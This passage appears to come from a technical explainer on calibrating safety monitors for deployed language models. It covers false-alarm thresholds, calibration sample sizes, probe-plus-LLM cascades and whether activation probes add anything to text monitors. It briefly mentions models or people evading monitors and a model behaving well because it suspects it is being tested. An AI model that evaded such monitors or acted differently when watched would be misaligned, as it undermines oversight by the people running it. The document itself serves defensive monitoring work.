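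*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) also counts at most one alarm per output or conversation. Its monitor uses a single threshold and raises an alarm the first time a separate model's safety score falls below it. The paper compares this monitor with *E-valuator* (2025), a more complex method that accumulates evidence at each step and limits the chance of any false alarm over an agent's whole task. On maths problems, E-valuator caught more wrong solutions, but the single threshold caught them sooner, after about half the steps. When an alarm has to stop a harmful reply, raising it early may matter more than catching a few extra cases.

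### How many ordinary conversations calibration takes

Suppose a team wants to be 95% confident that its alarm goes off in at most 5% of ordinary conversations. If it has scores from m ordinary conversations, the strictest threshold it can take from them is the highest score, so that the alarm goes off only when a new conversation scores higher.

Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all ordinary conversations reach or exceed. If at least one of the m scores is t or higher, the threshold is at least t and the limit holds. The limit can fail only if all m scores are below t. Each one has a 95% chance of being below t, so for independent conversations the chance of failure is

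0.95ᵐ

This has to be 5% or less. For 58 conversations it is 5.1%, and for 59 it is 4.8%, so the minimum is 59. In general, for a limit α and an accepted chance of failure δ,

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Highest acceptable false alarm rate | Ordinary conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The lower rows matter most for a large service. At a million conversations a day, a 5% false alarm rate produces 50,000 false alarms a day, and even a 0.1% rate produces 1,000. The sampled conversations also have to be independent, so 59 chats from one user aren't enough.

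With the minimum of 59 ordinary conversations, a team can set a threshold, but it is usually too strict. The threshold has to be the highest of the 59 scores, which a new ordinary conversation exceeds on average only 1.7% of the time (1 in 60). The team therefore loses recall by staying far below its false alarm limit. With more data, it can use a lower score. In the refusal test, Gao had 372 ordinary requests and could set the 5% threshold at the twelfth-highest score, which new requests would exceed about 3.2% of the time. The high-stakes test had only 69 ordinary messages for calibration, so the threshold had to be the highest score, and the combined monitor's false alarm rate on new messages was 0.7%.

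A weaker guarantee needs less data. One method that Schirmer and colleagues tested keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average, over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. For a 5% limit, 19 safe examples are enough, but there is then a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the team's threshold has a false alarm rate above 5%. This risk may be acceptable if a false alarm only triggers another automatic check, but not if it blocks a customer's reply.

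When there isn't enough data, Gao abstains from setting a threshold. Gao's fourth test, in which an agent operated business software through a web browser, had only 23 independent ordinary cases for calibration. The activation monitor's AUROC was 0.874, but 23 cases can't support even a 10% limit, since the strictest they can support is about 12%. A monitor without a threshold raises no false alarms, so Gao reports the result as an abstention instead of a false alarm rate of 0%. A team without enough data can keep recording scores and collecting ordinary conversations until it can set a threshold.

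### Calibrating on ordinary traffic

These guarantees hold only if the calibration conversations come from the same kind of traffic as the deployed ones. In the AgentDojo test, Gao had 100 calibration cases and used the fifth-highest score for the 10% limit. If the test cases had been similar to the calibration cases, there would have been about a 0.2% chance of seeing 14 or more false alarms in 75. The two sets of tasks very likely differed in a way that affected the scores, although both came from the same benchmark.

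A monitor can also stay within an overall false-alarm limit while having a much higher rate in one group. At the 5% limit, the text-only monitor raised two false alarms, a rate of 2.7% across all AgentDojo cases. Both came from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, where the rate was 14%. A company that promises a limit for each language or product needs enough calibration data for each one.

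Public chat logs can provide a first estimate of the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's systems for blocking requests for help with weapons. Two earlier versions, set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Refusals were therefore rarer in production than on the public log, whereas Tehabsim and colleagues had underestimated false alarms severalfold by using the curated Dolly prompts. Since the error can go either way, the final threshold should be set using the product's own traffic.

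A team can collect that traffic by running the monitor in shadow mode, where it scores conversations but takes no action. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month with their newest system, which would have refused 0.05% of queries. That figure includes any real attacks as well as false alarms, so people need to label a sample of the flagged conversations before the team adjusts the threshold.

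Calibrating a threshold on ordinary traffic will limit only false alarms, so recall needs a separate test. People or models may also deliberately try to evade the monitor.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A single threshold often can't give both high recall and few false alarms. A cascade eases this conflict by using a probe to choose which conversations to send to a language model, which takes more compute to run. The probe's threshold can then be low, because a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't interrupt anyone.

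In the earlier example of a million passages, 1,000 expressed desperation, and a threshold of 3 caught half of them with a precision of 27%. Lowering the threshold to 1.6 would catch 919 desperate passages and about 54,700 others. Suppose a language model then reads all of these passages and accepts 90% of the desperate ones and 1% of the others. It would flag about 827 desperate passages and 547 others, for a recall of 83% and a precision of 60%.

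This calculation assumes that the language model's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. But the ordinary passages that reach the second stage are those that scored high on the probe, and the language model may also misclassify them more often than average. The cascade also can't recover the 81 desperate passages that scored below 1.6, because they never reach the language model.

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds on a probe's score to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini. A prompt counts as harmless below the lower threshold and harmful above the upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. Passing about 8% of prompts to Flash gave fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, but the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the evidence for better accuracy is weak. The savings are much clearer, since at another setting the combination had a slightly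 lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

McKenzie and colleagues' results show why a second stage is useful. Their probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, but at a 1% false positive rate the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. When they sent the cases nearest the probe's median score to a language model and averaged the two scores, they could usually match that language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute, though they didn't beat their strongest language model.

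The researchers measured the cascade by AUROC, so their result doesn't show how many more cases an alarm would catch at a 1% false positive rate. Choosing cases near the median also makes sense only because half of their test examples were high-stakes. If 0.1% of conversations are desperate, the median conversation is almost certainly ordinary, and the uncertain ones are near the top of the ranking.

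Anthropic's newest system handles this by sending only high-scoring conversations to the second stage. In the month of shadow deployment, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged roughly 1 in 110 of those conversations. The final score weights the probe at 55% and a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 at 45%. Combining the two worked well partly because their scores on attempted jailbreaks agreed less than those of two text classifiers did. The system needed about 40 times less computation than running an earlier classifier on all traffic. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports a remaining overhead of about 1%.

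### What activations add to the text

A language model can look for desperation by reading the conversation, so a team should ask what the direction adds. Gao gives a short argument that, in one sense, it can't add anything. Let O be everything in the model's input, A the activations, and Y the fact the monitor is trying to predict. A fixed model computes its activations from its input:

A = f(O)

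Anyone who knows O and has the model can work out A. Once O is known, learning A therefore provides no further information about Y, which in the notation of information theory is

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The activations A are a function f of the text O, so any alarm rule h(A) on the activations is also a rule h(f(O)) on the text. The best possible text monitor is therefore at least as good as the best possible activation monitor.

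The argument holds only if the text monitor has the full input. If the monitor reads only the user's last message, the activations may contain information it lacks, from earlier messages or the developer's instructions. The argument also doesn't account for how much computation f takes. A number determines its prime factors, but having the factors already written down saves a lot of work. Similarly, a small text classifier may never learn to reproduce what a much larger model has computed.

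Probes need little extra computation because the assistant already computes the activations to reply. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes used about a millionth of the computation of language-model monitors with similar performance. Kramár and colleagues estimate a reduction of more than 10,000 times. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. In Gao's measurements, recording the activations caused no detectable delay for a single request, so a monitor could score the request before the agent acts.

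A signal that takes little compute still has to detect errors well. Schirmer and colleagues tried replacing their separate scoring model with the probabilities that the monitored model gave to its own words. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, these probabilities detected around half the wrong maths solutions, compared with over 90% for the scoring model. The test used output probabilities, so it isn't direct evidence against concept directions.

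How much activations appear to add depends on the text monitor they are compared with. In Gao's high-stakes test, the text monitor used only word-based features, and McKenzie and colleagues had already found that a large language model could beat their probes on such messages. The refusal test is stronger evidence because its text monitor included three predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model. The AgentDojo text monitor included similar predictions, but adding activations didn't improve detection at either limit.

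In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read activations help explain a model's behaviour. They looked for odd replies to real prompts, edited the prompts, and measured whether the behaviour changed. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in 1 of 30.

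Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. In one condition it saw only the original conversation. In the others it could also use one of three tools:

- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words
- a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each direction

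No tool beat reading the conversation alone. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The result held for a second target model and for predictors from two other companies. The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were mostly visible in the conversation already. Descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

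This test was about predicting causes and didn't include a concept direction used as an alarm. A "desperate" direction could detect desperation reliably without helping anyone predict what a prompt edit would do. The test also favours reading the conversation, because it covers only behaviours that a change to the prompt can explain. The accompanying post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, suggests that activations are more likely to help where inputs and outputs reveal little. One example is a model that behaves well because it suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested.

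The post also points out that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards have no comparison with someone who reads only the transcript. A team can make this comparison for its own monitor by giving a language model the full conversations and a written definition of desperation, setting both monitors to the same false alarm rate per conversation, and comparing their recall on the same labelled sample. Readers can then check the conversations that only the direction flagged. If these are mostly shop notices and fiction, the direction is mainly useful as a first stage that takes little compute. If they include desperate people whom the language model missed, the direction also improves detection.
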